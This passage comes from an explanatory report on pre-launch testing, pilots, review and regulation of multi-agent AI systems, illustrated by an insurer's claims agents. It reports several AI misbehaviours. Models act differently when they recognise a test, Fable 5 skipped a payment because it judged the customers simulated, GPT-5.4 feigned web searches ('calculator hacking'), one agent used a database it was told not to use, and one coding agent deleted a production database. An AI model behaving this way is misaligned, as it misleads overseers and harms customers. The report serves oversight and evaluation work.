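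Figures from Anthropic also suggest that the effect is growing. They concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

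An agent that believes it is in a simulation can behave better or worse than it would in live use. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If the insurer's payment agent reasoned this way, it would behave worse in the sandbox than in live use.

Other results suggest a smaller effect. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes the behavioural effects so far as modest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

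Some evaluators have withheld results or conclusions because a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment for the same reason.

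Recognising a test probably affects how often the insurer's agents take shortcuts more than how often they misread dates. An agent that cannot read a crumpled receipt will not read it better because it suspects a test, but it might follow the rules on missing documents more carefully if it believes someone is checking. The insurer can run the same claims with and without a notice that they are a test. If the failure rates differ, the insurer should not use the lower one as its forecast. If they match, it still cannot rule out an effect, because the agents may have recognised the test both times.

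### Comparing predictions with live results

The best way to find out how well tests predict live behaviour is to record a prediction before launch and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted the misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in live conversations.

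OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the live results, but reconstructed their predictions for earlier models afterwards. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For example, if the live rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction was about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

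The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it has searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and the two sources of error sometimes partly cancelled out.

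For GPT-5.4, assuming that misbehaviour rates would stay the same as in the previous model worked nearly as well overall as the simulation. The simulation's estimate was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. It was more useful for large changes, with a closer estimate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Once the claims system is live, the insurer can therefore use the current version's failure rate as a first guess for the next version, but it has no such figure before the first launch.

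Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. Williams and colleagues simulated them using about 120,000 records of coding agents at work for OpenAI staff, with a language model imitating the tools. A second model compared real and simulated runs, and at first it picked the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The share rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be chance. The copy of the code helped partly because the imitating model could run commands in it instead of inventing the results.

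These results are only a rough guide for the insurer. The main study left out conversations with attached files, whereas most insurance claims come with invoices or photographs. It predicted a single reply, while an error in the claims system may pass through three handoffs before the insurer pays. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2,000 claims a week, the insurer would take almost two years to process 200,000 claims.

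Live measurements can be misleading too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one agent after its launch and found that changes in who reviewed its work had hidden an improvement. The agent's performance also sometimes changed when the records showed no new release. Support requests related to the agent's work, which served as an independent check, fell relative to both another kind of request and the estimated amount of work.

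Suppose a strict handler scores the insurer's sandbox letters and finds 4% of them misleading. After launch, a more lenient colleague finds 2% of the live letters misleading. The insurer might conclude that the agents do better with real customers, although only the reviewer has changed. Both handlers should therefore score a shared sample of sandbox and live letters, without knowing which letters are live.

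### The safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for the gap. Multiply the failure rate in the sandbox, p, by a safety factor, n:

estimated live rate = p × n

The factor used to scale a sandbox error rate up to an expected live rate should be small for a well-validated simulation of a limited setting and larger for a simulation of a complex one. If an insurer's system pays 0.5% of claims wrongly in the sandbox and the insurer chooses a factor of 4, it should expect a live rate of 2%. At 2,000 claims a week, that is 40 wrong payments instead of 10.

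The factor of 4 is a judgement that can't be calculated from sandbox results. In OpenAI's results, a factor of 4 would have been more than enough for a typical prediction, but it would have raised the forecast for calculator hacking only from 1.7 to 6.8 cases per 100,000, far below the actual 35.2.

Multiplication also fails when the sandbox shows no failures, because any factor times zero is zero. In the earlier test, none of the 200 payments with a false account number went to the false account. The insurer should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/200 or 1.5%, by the factor of four, which gives 6%. If it receives 104 claims a year with a false account number, up to about six could be paid to the false account. Without the factor, the limit would be about three every two years.

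The same reasoning applies to rates above zero, because a small test may have found too few failures by luck. Both tests in the table found a failure rate of 0.5%.

| Failures in the test | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Bound × 4 | Wrong payments a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 4.2% | 84 |
| 50 of 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% | 51 |

The bound accounts for the number of sandbox runs, and the factor accounts for differences between the sandbox and live use. More runs reduce only the first uncertainty. The results in the table are cautious limits, and the insurer shouldn't present them as its best estimate.

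A single factor for the whole system would be too crude. The program that blocks duplicate payments will run the same code after launch, so it may need only a small factor. The letters may need a larger one because they depend on how real customers write, which the sandbox imitates less well. Multiplying by a factor can also give impossible rates for common failures, since 30% times 4 is 120%. And no factor can account for failures the sandbox cannot produce, such as handlers who stop reading held payments after months of correct results.

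With pilot data, the insurer can replace the judgement with an estimate. If 12 of the first 1,000 live payments are wrong, the live rate is 1.2%. Dividing by the sandbox rate of 0.5% gives a factor of 2.4. With only 12 failures, the true factor could plausibly be from 1.2 to 4.2, even if the sandbox rate were exact, so the insurer would have no good reason yet to abandon its original 4. Reid and colleagues also caution that closer human supervision during a pilot can hide problems that emerge later, which would make the estimate too low.

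### Narrowing the gap

A forecast might be wrong by a factor of four, or even 21, but some sandbox results are useful without an accurate forecast. When the payment service paid a reopened claim twice, the engineers had found a real fault and could repair it without knowing how often customers would encounter it. Forecast error is a bigger problem for clean results, which the insurer may be tempted to treat as proof of safety.

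Reid and colleagues recommend basing confidence on several kinds of evidence that agree. The insurer could compare the error rate on synthetic claims with the rate on masked real claims and with the judgement of experienced handlers. If the agents make errors on 0.5% of synthetic claims but 1.5% of masked ones, the synthetic claims are probably too easy, and engineers can look for what makes the masked claims harder. Agreement is less reassuring if the methods share a weakness. For example, if two sandboxes use the same typed invoices, neither would reveal the trouble agents have with crumpled receipts.

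Replaying records of live use reduces the guesswork about what customers will do. Williams and colleagues found that recent records worked best, but old ones still helped. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Before its first launch, the insurer can replay claims that people handled. Later, it can run each new version of the agents on recent live cases.

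An insurer that buys its AI agents may not be able to do this itself. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see records of real use, because those records are private. But the insurer can ask the supplier for the supplier's earlier predictions and the live rates that followed.

Releasing a changed system gradually limits the harm if the forecast is wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5–10% of traffic at first, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and reversing the change if results get worse. This suits a busy website better than the insurer, because 5% of the insurer's claims over 48 hours is only about 29 if claims arrive evenly. With a true failure rate of 2%, there would be about a 56% chance of seeing no failures in that sample. The insurer would need a much longer trial to distinguish 2% from 0.5%, although two days might be enough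 to reveal a fault that affected most claims.

The insurer can also allow outcomes other than pass or fail. Zhan and colleagues compare simulated and real trials to decide whether to clear an agent for use, abstain from a verdict or escalate the case before launch. The insurer could clear its system to handle simple claims on which its synthetic and masked tests agree. It could abstain on claims submitted by customers' own AI assistants, and send those to a human handler until it has seen enough of them to judge.

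## Deciding to go live, running a pilot and testing again

The insurer now has its sandbox results and a forecast of how often the agents will fail with real customers. Somebody has to decide whether the results and forecast are good enough to let the agents handle real claims, and under what limits. The insurer makes this decision at least twice, once before the pilot and again before full use.

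### The evidence file

The testers compile an evidence file for the reviewers, containing the hazard log with every result filled in, the versions tested, the traces of failed runs, and the forecast with its safety factor. The file also lists what the sandbox could not test, such as handlers' habits over months, and describes how staff would stop the agents and process claims by hand.

*Agent Risk Management*, an essay on supervising agents in banks, suggests a standard for such a file. It interprets revised US guidance as leaving each institution to define its own tests and thresholds, show its results, and explain why a serious, informed outsider would find the approach reasonable. The insurer could ask a manager from another department to read the file, then see whether that manager reaches the same conclusion as the testers.

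The file should include every run of each test. A check that stops, on average, nine in ten inflated amounts has about a 1% chance of passing the invoice test. If engineers ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, that chance would rise to about 10%.

### Four possible decisions

The reviewers can approve the system, approve it with limits, send it back or refuse it.

| Decision | When it fits | In the claims example |
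|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets every pass mark, and the residual risk is acceptable | After a successful pilot, the agents handle all claims up to $5,000 |
| Approve with limits | The evidence supports only part of the planned use | The agents handle 5% of claims for four weeks and pay no more than $500 each |
| Send back | Engineers can probably repair the fault | The payment service paid a reopened claim twice, so engineers change it and rerun all 400 claims |
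| Refuse | No affordable control reduces the risk enough, or a simpler system would do as well | One agent makes no more errors than four and has no handoffs to go wrong |

A limit can apply to an agent's authority as well as its workload. The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents* gives the example of a bank that lets an agent prepare a payment but requires a person to execute it.

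DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, has set a limit of this kind. According to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, a chain of 70 to 80 agents prepares the credit memos the bank uses to approve loans to large companies. A relationship manager then questions the system about its conclusions and asks for evidence. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's data and transformation chief, said the ability to build agents was advancing perhaps five times as fast as the ability to control them. The ratio is illustrative, but the gap is why the bank is withholding autonomy until controls catch up.

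Software should enforce the decision wherever possible. The $500 limit belongs in the payment service, where the agents cannot change it. Deloitte's *Automating agentic AI governance for banks* also recommends deployment gates, which check that the system has risk approval and the required controls before release. Such a gate would prevent an engineer from launching a version that the reviewers had sent back.

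### Who accepts the risk and who can block

Some risk always remains, and IMDA tells organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it. Its framework does not specify who should accept it. At the insurer, the claims manager could accept losses up to a set amount, because they answer for the department's budget and customers. A senior executive would have to accept anything larger. Whoever accepts the risk should sign a specific statement, such as "up to 40 wrong payments a week at full volume", to prevent later disputes about what they approved.

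Compliance staff should be able to block a launch that would break a legal duty, and security staff should be able to block one that would let a thief collect customers' money. Neither group should accept the risk on behalf of the business. Anyone who blocks a launch should explain in writing what evidence would change their mind. The claims manager can then appeal to an executive who is not responsible for meeting the launch date.

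The chair of such a committee does not have to be a technologist. Steve Albrecht, who chairs HSBC's AI Review Committee, is a lawyer. He argues in HSBC's *There's a risk in missing the AI opportunity* that good decisions need technology experts as well as risk, control, legal and regulatory staff.

Testers need to be independent of the development team because the faults they find can delay the launch, and the team has a deadline to meet. If the head of development sets the testers' bonuses, a tester who finds a fault two days before launch has a reason to call it minor. The testers should therefore report to someone else, and their findings should go into the evidence file without edits from the developers.

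Reid and colleagues noted in 2026 that organisations already separate duties among people, so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. The same rule would stop developers from approving their own releases. A small company could follow it by hiring an outside tester or having two teams test each other's systems. Reid and colleagues do not compare the faults found by independent and in-house testers, so the case for independence rests on incentives.

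### How the review itself can fail

A review can become a formality. Reviewers who have approved 30 launches in a row may sign the next one after reading only the summary. IMDA treats very few rejections and very short response times as warning signs in people who approve agents' actions, and suggests asking them for a written reason when the risk is high. The insurer can apply both ideas to its launch reviewers. It could also plant a flaw in an evidence file, such as results from an old version of the payment agent, and see which reviewers notice. Reid and colleagues recommend planted errors for testing human oversight, but report no results from launch reviews.

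Responsibility can be unclear when several departments sign the same form. Compliance and security may each assume that the other checked the account numbers. Blame is also hard to assign after an incident, because harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning accountability in advance, for example to system owners or control owners. They also want every agent to have its own identity, linked to a named person. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that GovTech is building a registry of who owns each agent and what it does, as Singapore's government prepares to give agents to about 150,000 public officers.

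Reviewers may also be tempted to change a pass mark after they see the results. If the invoice check had held 188 inflated amounts, someone would probably have argued that this was close enough. The original mark might have been too strict, so reviewers need a way to change it. They can record the reason, have someone who has not seen the results set the new mark, and test the check again on new claims.

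Some reviewers don't understand the technology and defer to the engineers. IMDA advises every team involved with agents to learn how they work and where they fail. Clearer explanations also help. Before a user approves a complicated command, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy describes it and any side effects in plain language. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, as Reid and colleagues warned in 2025. Before the meeting, each reviewer should follow one failed claim through the original records and explain where it went wrong. Any reviewer who can't do this needs training or a colleague who can.

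A slow review can push staff towards unapproved tools. A claims handler who has waited six months for an approved assistant may start pasting customers' letters into a personal one. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve an agent for themselves, without the risk and compliance checks that slow organisations down. ABA Banking Journal (2025) advises banks to list every AI tool in use, including those that staff introduced informally. The insurer will get a more complete list if it does not punish staff for admitting that they use unapproved tools.

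DBS lets its staff build personal and team agents as a permitted alternative to unapproved tools, but keeps these agents away from its production systems. In-house developers build the agents that touch production, under the bank's usual software controls. The policy gives staff less reason to hide what they use and limits the damage if an agent fails, although an agent without production access can still give someone bad advice. Computer Weekly does not report whether the policy has reduced the use of unapproved tools.

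Faster reviews would reduce the delay. Deloitte suggests reusing assessments that an underlying platform has already passed and letting AI "Risk Agents" settle most cases. Reuse saves time, but a platform assessment does not cover how the insurer's four agents interact. AI reviewers are a greater concern because they may share the blind spots of the agents they assess. The insurer could use them to check whether a file is complete and leave the decision to people.

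### When nobody can list what an agent might do

A risk assessor can list what the payment agent can do because it has few tools. But if the insurer wanted a general-purpose "digital worker" that reads email, uses any office program and takes on whatever the claims department needs, nobody could list everything it might do. Reid and colleagues consider this an open problem and discuss three responses.

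Organisations usually narrow the actions agents are permitted to take until an ordinary risk assessment can cover them. In a case study published by IMDA, Bank of Singapore's agents help to document where customers' wealth came from. They extract figures, draft and check, but they start work only when a set procedure triggers them, and people make the decisions. DBS limits how many steps a chain of agents can take and adds checks between stages. The objection to such limits is that the organisation gives up much of what a general-purpose agent could do. Agents can also still cause unexpected harm by combining permitted actions.

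Another response is for people to approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent itself. The worker might propose to email three repairers, compare their quotes and book the cheapest, and a handler would approve or change the plan. But if each of the insurer's 2,000 weekly claims needed one five-minute approval, handlers would spend 167 hours a week on them, which is more than four full-time jobs. They would probably also start approving plans without reading them. Tencent lets users relax approvals on low-risk projects for this reason.

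The agent may also depart from the approved plan. Panchmatia gave the example of an agent that can query two databases but is told to use only one, then finds that using both is faster and does so. He said this had happened elsewhere in the industry, though not at DBS. The bank wants any deviation flagged and the process halted for review.

Approving limits for a whole batch of work takes less time than approving each step. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director approves which employee records the agent can use and the most it can pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This works because each payroll run resembles the last, but not every task an agent might do is so repetitive.

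The remaining response is to treat the agent like an apprentice and widen its authority as it builds a record of good work. Stability Solutions, a data company based in the US and Singapore, does something similar with an agent that answers outsiders' questions. Employees read each incoming message before the agent does, and the company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. In its account of the case, IMDA does not say how much evidence would be enough to drop the check.

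Reid and colleagues object that an organisation can't punish an agent or hold it answerable, so it isn't accountable in the way an apprentice is. A year of good work is also evidence about only one version of the agent, and a new model may behave differently. Success at one task is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a person, because language models have such uneven abilities. For example, an agent that has processed 5,000 broken-window claims correctly may still mishandle its first house-fire claim.

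For the claims system, the insurer can combine the first and last responses by keeping the payment agent's permitted actions narrow and raising the payment limit as evidence accumulates. The digital worker should wait, or begin with work that nobody outside the department will see.

### The claims pilot

The reviewers approve a four-week pilot on 5% of claims, with a limit of $500 per claim:

2,000 claims a week × 5% × 4 weeks = 400 claims

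400 claims × $500 = $200,000

If each claim is paid only once, the insurer can pay out no more than $200,000, even if every payment is wrong. Sandbox testing showed that this assumption is unsafe when a handler reopened a claim under a new number. The insurer should therefore also keep the pilot's money in a separate account that holds no more than $200,000. Neither limit prevents other harm, such as a wrongful refusal or a letter that reveals someone's injury.

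The sandbox error rate of 0.5%, multiplied by a safety factor of 4, gives a forecast of 2%:

400 claims × 2% = 8 wrong payments

To count the failures, the insurer needs the right answer for each claim, and the claims no longer come with one. An experienced handler could assess each claim without seeing the agents' decision. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take about 133 hours.

The reviewers also decide in advance what would stop the pilot.

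| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Money goes to an account that is not in the customer record, or a claim is paid twice | Stop the pilot at the first case |
| A letter contains another customer's private details | Stop the pilot at the first case |
| An agent tries to use a system outside its permissions | Suspend that agent until security staff have read the trace |
| The number of wrong payments reaches 14 | Stop the pilot |
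| Handlers fall more than a day behind with their checks | Accept no new claims until they catch up |

In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase likewise mentions detecting when an agent uses resources outside its authority.

The limit of 14 allows for bad luck. If the true failure rate is 2%, the pilot has about a 3% chance of reaching 14 wrong payments, and if the true rate is 4%, it has about a 73% chance. The insurer would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of missing a failure rate twice its forecast. A lower limit would catch more bad systems but also stop more good ones.

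Somebody must have the authority to stop the agents immediately, without a meeting. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers should also be able to revoke an agent's access to tools, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch to manual work. Stopping an agent must also stop any agents it has started. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. The insurer should practise the switch to manual work while its handlers still know how to do the job. They can easily take back 100 claims a week, but 2,000 would be much harder a year after full launch.

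Suppose the pilot ends with eight wrong payments. The measured rate matches the forecast, but the 95% upper bound is 3.6%, or 72 wrong payments a week at full volume. The pilot also provides little evidence about rare hazards. If one claim in 1,000 contains a false account number, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 does. The pilot also doesn't show how the agents perform with 2,000 claims a week or with complicated claims near $5,000. The insurer should next raise either the share of claims or the payment limit. If it raised both and the failure rate went up, it would not know which change was responsible.

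### How close supervision hides faults

A pilot may involve closer human supervision than full use will, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. At the insurer, a handler might read each claim before payment and correct whatever looks wrong. If the agents propose eight wrong payments and handlers stop six, two reach customers, a rate of 0.5%. An insurer that plans to remove this check after the pilot should base its decision on all eight wrong proposals.

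Recording each proposed payment before a handler changes it catches only some of the problems that handlers fix, because they may also step in before a payment is proposed. If a handler rewrites the coverage agent's note "water damage covered" to exclude the corroded pipe, the assessment agent never has to interpret the vague version. No error then occurs during the pilot, and the first one appears after the handler has returned to other work.

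The insurer can reduce supervision during the pilot. In the first two weeks, handlers might check every payment before it goes out. In the last two, they could let the agents work without intervening and check payments later the same day, with the $500 limit still in place. If the error rate then rises, the handlers were probably doing some of the agents' work. If the true error rate is 2%, there is only about a 1% chance of two or fewer wrong payments, so a result that low suggests that the forecast error rate was too high or someone is fixing errors before they are counted.

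### GovTech's phased release

IMDA's framework describes how GovTech has released coding agents in phases. GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, then Claude Code in April 2026. Before the release, it tested for common failures and threats, including invented output, manipulation of the agents and compromised tool servers, and added controls against them.

In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because the agency could train a small group of developers more easily than the whole government. They could use the agents only on non-critical systems that held less sensitive data. The agents also could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data.

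During this phase, GovTech prepared the controls for the next one. It set up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. Testers then attacked these safeguards. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case in mid-2026. This phase extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, and then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's developers get tool connections first, starting with the design program Figma, and the other groups follow in the same order.

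GovTech also changed its controls as a result of the first phase. Developers had to approve too many actions, so it let them choose a sandbox in which agents could run some commands without their approval. It also dropped a complicated local setup that had discouraged people from using the approved route to outside tools. The most useful lesson for the insurer may be that people will work around a control that gets in their way.

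IMDA's account does not give the number of failures or the criteria for starting the second phase, or mention any incident that delayed it. It therefore shows how an organisation can stage a release, but not that staging prevented harm. The agents also work alongside developers who can read the code, whereas nobody at the insurer will read most claims after launch.

According to GovTech Singapore's *Building better, faster*, the approved tools an engineer can use depend on their role and the sensitivity of the code. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* reports that GovTech's technology chief, Chang Sau Sheong, thinks coding agents are forcing governments to classify code as they have long classified data. The insurer could similarly classify claims and let the agents handle broken windows before injuries.

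### Which changes need a new test or a new review

Approval applies to the version the reviewers saw. IMDA recommends defining in advance which events trigger a new review, including changes to models and tools, changes in the business or the law, and unusual or worsening behaviour. It also grades changes by risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

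This seems to conflict with the view of Reid and colleagues that an agent with a reworded prompt is effectively a different agent. The insurer can follow both by running tests after every change and holding a review meeting only after some changes. At the earlier price of 10 cents per agent run, one pass through the three tests costs about $1,000 and needs little staff time, while a full review takes several people away from their work.

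| Change | Tests | Review |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All sandbox tests, a new check of the LLM judge and a short pilot | Full |
| Reworded prompt | Tests of that agent, then of all four together | The hazard owners read the results, with a full review if a test fails or an error rate rises |
| New tool or permission | Attacks through the tool, then all sandbox tests | Full if the tool can change records, send messages or move money |
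| New agent | The agent alone, each pair that includes it, then the whole system | Full, starting with a new map |
| New law or company rule | Claims that fall just inside and just outside the rule | Compliance staff first update the hazards and pass marks |

A fifth agent that shares the case file would add four new pairs of agents to the existing six. A new law might make an old pass mark useless even without requiring any change to the software. For example, if a regulator requires insurers to explain every refusal within five days, a letter that passed last month could now be too late.

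Some changes happen outside the insurer. A supplier may update its model, or customers may start filing claims through their own AI assistants. Reid and colleagues advised in 2025 comparing current performance with performance at launch, which can reveal a decline too slow to notice in any single week. ABA Banking Journal similarly recommends recurring oversight instead of one-time audits, because these systems evolve. The insurer could rerun its main tests every quarter even if it has changed nothing.

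### Returning live incidents to the hazard log

Suppose that in the third week of the pilot a customer files a claim on the insurer's website and then emails the same form. The intake agent opens two cases. Because they have different numbers, the duplicate-payment block does not prevent the payment agent from paying both, and the pilot stops under the rules above.

Staff save the traces, which nobody should be able to delete, and search earlier claims for other customers who were paid twice. The payment systems manager, who owns this hazard, adds the new cause to the log and revises the hazard's likelihood. Engineers then recreate the incident in the sandbox with invented customers and confirm that the old version pays twice before they repair it. Otherwise, a passed test after the repair might only mean that the test never reproduced the fault. They might repair it by making the payment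 service compare the customer, date and event as well as the claim number.

The new version has to pass the new test and all the old ones, because a fix can break something else. It also needs a test with two genuine claims from the same customer on the same day, since the stricter comparison might block the second. The reviewers then decide whether to restart the pilot, and the duplicate form stays permanently in the test set. IMDA recommends using findings from monitoring to update tests.

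Near misses belong in the log too. If a handler had noticed the second payment in time, the insurer would have lost nothing, but the fault would have been the same. Handlers are more likely to report near misses if doing so takes a minute and does not count against them.

The insurer cannot learn much of this from other companies. Reid and colleagues report that public databases include only incidents that have become public, mostly dramatic ones such as a coding agent deleting a live production database. Companies find subtler failures internally and rarely report them, so the insurer's own log may be its only record of how agents mishandle ordinary claims.

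## What regulators expect and the sandboxes they run

So far the insurer has chosen its own tests, pass marks and reviewers. Regulators could restrict those choices, but as of December 2026 few of their rules cover groups of agents. The table compares four documents an organisation might consult before a launch. Only the EU's AI Act is binding, and its testing requirement does not apply yet.

| Document | Legal force | Covers agents? | Tests before launch | Who reviews |
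|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes, like other AI systems | Required for high-risk uses, from December 2027 at the earliest | Usually the provider itself |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Yes, including multi-agent systems | Recommended, for agents singly and together | Suggested duties for several groups, but no set committee |
| US guidance on banks' models | Not enforceable | No | Described as good practice for other models | Clear roles, but no set committee |
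| US framework for examiners of national banks | Advice to examiners, with no new duties for banks | Yes, mainly generative and agentic AI | Suggested, in proportion to what is at stake | Suggested executives and owners for each use |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, but its strictest duties depend on the system's purpose. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The Act also lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not the payment of claims for burst pipes or damaged cars. The strictest duties would probably not apply to the claims system, although they would apply to a bank whose agents assess people's creditworthiness.

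The provider of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that developed it, must test it before launch against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The pass marks in a hazard log would help meet this duty. The Act does not require the tests to take place in a sandbox, and for most of the listed uses the provider can check its own compliance. An organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but compliance, technology and business staff do not have to review the system together.

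These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

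Other parts of the Act were not postponed. According to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the Act's transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, although Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions a transitional period. Under these obligations, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. These rules could affect the insurer if its intake agent chats with customers, even though claims payment is not on the high-risk list.

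### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026, deals with agents most directly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. IMDA revised the framework in May. Because it is voluntary, it is easier to revise than a law, but companies can ignore it.

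IMDA recommends testing agents together to find out whether they compete and what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one. It accepts tests in real environments as well as sandboxes, provided organisations weigh the risk of letting untested agents affect the outside world.

IMDA's framework also advises organisations to tell customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, and to name a human they can reach if the agent malfunctions or they disagree with its decision. The insurer's reviewers could check both before the pilot. Even if the average error rate is low, a customer whose claim the agents wrongly refuse needs someone to contact.

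Guidance on how to run the tests is less complete. In January, MDDI announced that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agentic applications. The framework, last updated in June, still refers readers to an older starter kit for applications built on language models, though it says agents will need new testing approaches.

### US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance that established independent model validation at US banks. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

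The guidance has little legal force, even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

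Although the guidance leaves out agents, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to banks that use them. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. According to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), six people familiar with the matter said in October that banking regulators were stepping up their scrutiny of AI.

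State regulators published their own material first. Their umbrella group released questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so more banks may face the state questions than the federal ones.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework creates no enforceable standards, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. But a bank can read the framework to learn what an examiner might ask.

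The OCC's framework has 16 components, including testing, human oversight, resilience and independent challenge. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it suggests that before launch a bank could write down what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what it is allowed to do and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank could then assess each use by factors such as reversibility, financial impact and autonomy. These suggestions closely resemble the map and hazard log from the joint review. The OCC also suggests that plans for containing failures could cover outside agents that use a bank's channels, such as a customer's own AI assistant.

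An American insurer answers mainly to state insurance regulators, so neither bank document applies to it. It could still use the OCC's list to check its evidence file for gaps.

Two other federal bodies have issued or drafted broader material. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, reports that the US Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial institutions in February. The framework adapts NIST's general AI risk framework and emphasises accountability, transparency and resilience. In April, NIST began work on a version for critical infrastructure. It also drafted a framework for testing and validating AI systems, and accepted comments on it until 6 October. None of this is binding, and the testing framework is still a draft, so it does not yet give insurers a settled method to follow.

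### The dispute over model-risk rules

Bankers and regulators disagree about whether rules written for pricing and credit models can be extended to agents. The consultancy PwC made a detailed case for extending them in *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), published before the agencies replaced the old guidance. The paper proposed treating each agent as a model and the assembled system as another. Each would have its own entry in the bank's register, listing its version number, purpose, performance thresholds and validation record.

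In the claims example, the register would have five entries, one for each of the four agents and one for the whole system. If engineers changed the assessment agent, both its entry and the system's would need a new version. If the insurer later used the intake agent for complaints, it could rely on some of the earlier tests but would have to check that their assumptions still held.

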